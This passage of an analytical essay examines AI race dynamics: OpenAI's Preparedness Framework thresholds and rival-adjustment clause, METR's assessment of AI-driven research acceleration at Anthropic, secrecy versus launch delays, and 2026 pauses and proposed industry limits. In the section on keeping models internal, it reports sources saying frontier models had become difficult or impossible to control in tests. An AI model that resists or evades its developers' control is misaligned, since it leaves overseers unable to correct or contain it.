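OpenAI did develop a way to measure the other kind of acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research. Its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, sets out which abilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. Besides the release limit on GPT-4o's scorecard, the first version barred OpenAI from further developing any model whose risk was above "high" after safeguards. The revised version made AI self-improvement one of three main categories. A model counts as "high" if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research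 engineer would, compared with 2024. It counts as "critical" if, among other possibilities, it lets OpenAI make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for months.

These thresholds are far more definite than anything in section 2.12, and they require OpenAI to act. But they concern what happens inside the company, so a model could fall well below "high" even if its launch led three rivals to double their spending.

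### When a rival takes less care

One part of the revised framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with high-risk abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the release has changed the overall danger and find that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to it. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

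The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less once someone else has made the same ability freely available. If anyone can get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by withholding them and still inconveniences its legitimate users.

Critics can reasonably object that this is a written plan for lowering standards in response to competition, the first danger in OpenAI's own definition of acceleration risk. The last condition does limit how far standards could fall. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 4, OpenAI could lower its own to 5, but no further unless the rival's fell too. If both companies followed the rule, neither could start a downward spiral, because each would have to stay above the other. But the least careful developer, who follows no such rule, determines how low everyone else can go.

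The 2023 forecasters considered how OpenAI's behaviour would affect its rivals, while the clause in the framework covers the reverse. If other companies have similar clauses, a complete assessment of a launch would need to include the chance that it triggers them.

### Anthropic's redactions

A closer successor to section 2.12 came from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

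Here a company did weigh the effect on rivals and acted on it. But the redactions would also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. OpenAI had the same mixed motives when it withheld GPT-4's technical details. In its transparency index, Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI credit for disclosing how it filtered harmful material out of GPT-4's training data, but none for disclosing whether it had augmented the data, which would have interested a competitor more.

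METR's arrangement was better for readers than OpenAI's in 2023. METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence and say whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The redactions left the main conclusion intact, and that conclusion may have done the most to spur competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up over the next year. A rival's managers can conclude without the redacted pages that they should give their researchers more AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI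 in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had led many people to shorten their timelines.

METR's study also suggests how difficult the estimates OpenAI promised would be. Its researchers saw internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their estimate still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Estimating how one company's launch affects the rest of the industry would require similar access to several competitors. An earlier METR project, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, used forecasts, but it too was about AI speeding up research rather than companies provoking one another.

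### Withholding information and delaying a launch

Withholding technical details and delaying a launch can both slow a rival, but in different ways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival needs twelve months to match GPT-4 after seeing it, and that knowing how OpenAI built it would save four months.

| What OpenAI does | Launch | Rival catches up | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches in March and publishes its methods | March 2023 | November 2023 | 8 months |
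| Launches in March and withholds them | March 2023 | March 2024 | 12 months |
| Launches in September and withholds them | September 2023 | September 2024 | 12 months |
| Launches in September, but the rival was on its own schedule | September 2023 | March 2024 | 6 months |

Secrecy lengthens a company's lead over its rival. If the rival is waiting for the launch before it responds, a delay moves both companies' dates and doesn't change the lead. Otherwise, a delay shortens it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead lets the leader take more care, which makes secrecy look attractive. But secrecy doesn't stop customers, investors and frightened executives from reacting to the product itself.

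A company that delays a launch gives up revenue, while one that keeps its methods secret usually gains from doing so. By the reasoning of *Decoding Intentions*, secrecy is therefore poor evidence that a company is concerned about racing. Secrecy also deprives outside researchers and regulators of the means to check the company's safety claims. A delay has a fixed end and gives the developer time for more testing, whereas secrecy can last for years or end suddenly if someone leaks the information or changes jobs.

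### Keeping models inside the company

In November 2026 companies were considering a more drastic step than either. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources said this was because the models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests. They did not mention effects on rivals.

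An internal-only policy would still affect a race. Competitors could not study the model's answers or lose customers to it, but they would hear about it, as they did when a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The company could also keep using the model to build the next one, while the public and rivals saw less and less of what it had. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that such hidden leads make restraint harder to sustain.

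Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, since the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and neither spokesperson mentioned racing.

A few days later Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to help build its successors.

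The delay OpenAI's forecasters considered would have held back only a launch. Anthropic's training delay holds back the next model, and its 14-day wait limits how the company uses a finished one internally. Amodei said the purpose was better safeguards and that no safety incident had prompted the training delay. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he had recommended. The Straits Times linked the difference to pressure from investors and the race itself. Two weeks is enough to keep Anthropic from using a new model to develop the next one the day it is ready, but it would hardly change a rival's schedule.

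### Whether extra time in 2023 would have helped

Amodei has also given the most direct argument against slowing down in GPT-4's day, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought studying them to solve the problems of dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now wants to slow down because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

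This is a good argument against expecting much from six more months of research on GPT-4, but a weaker one against a delay meant to slow a race. If waiting in 2023 had pushed the whole industry's schedule back by six months, the models of 2026 would have arrived six months later, and the extra time would have come when Amodei thinks it is most useful. However, none of the delay would have remained by 2026 if rivals had made up the lost time within a year, or if more chips had accumulated in the meantime.

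Amodei accepts that his company contributes to the problem. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which other developers copy a successful company's safety practices. This works best for the leading company, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the strategy induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which he considers a bad trade-off if the best practices are still inadequate. He added that a company can also set a good example from second place, as Amodei allows. Neither estimated the size of the acceleration, although their disagreement depends on it.

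In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits as a way around the trade-off (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). The measure would be perplexity, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower perplexity means better predictions. It is the loss that OpenAI forecast for GPT-4, expressed on another scale. Because developers can predict it from smaller models, a limit could in principle apply before anyone trains the large one.

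Perplexity would be a more objective trigger than a forecaster's opinion about racing, but companies would have to measure it on the same text, and that text would have to be something none of them had trained on. Post-training can also make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still pull ahead.
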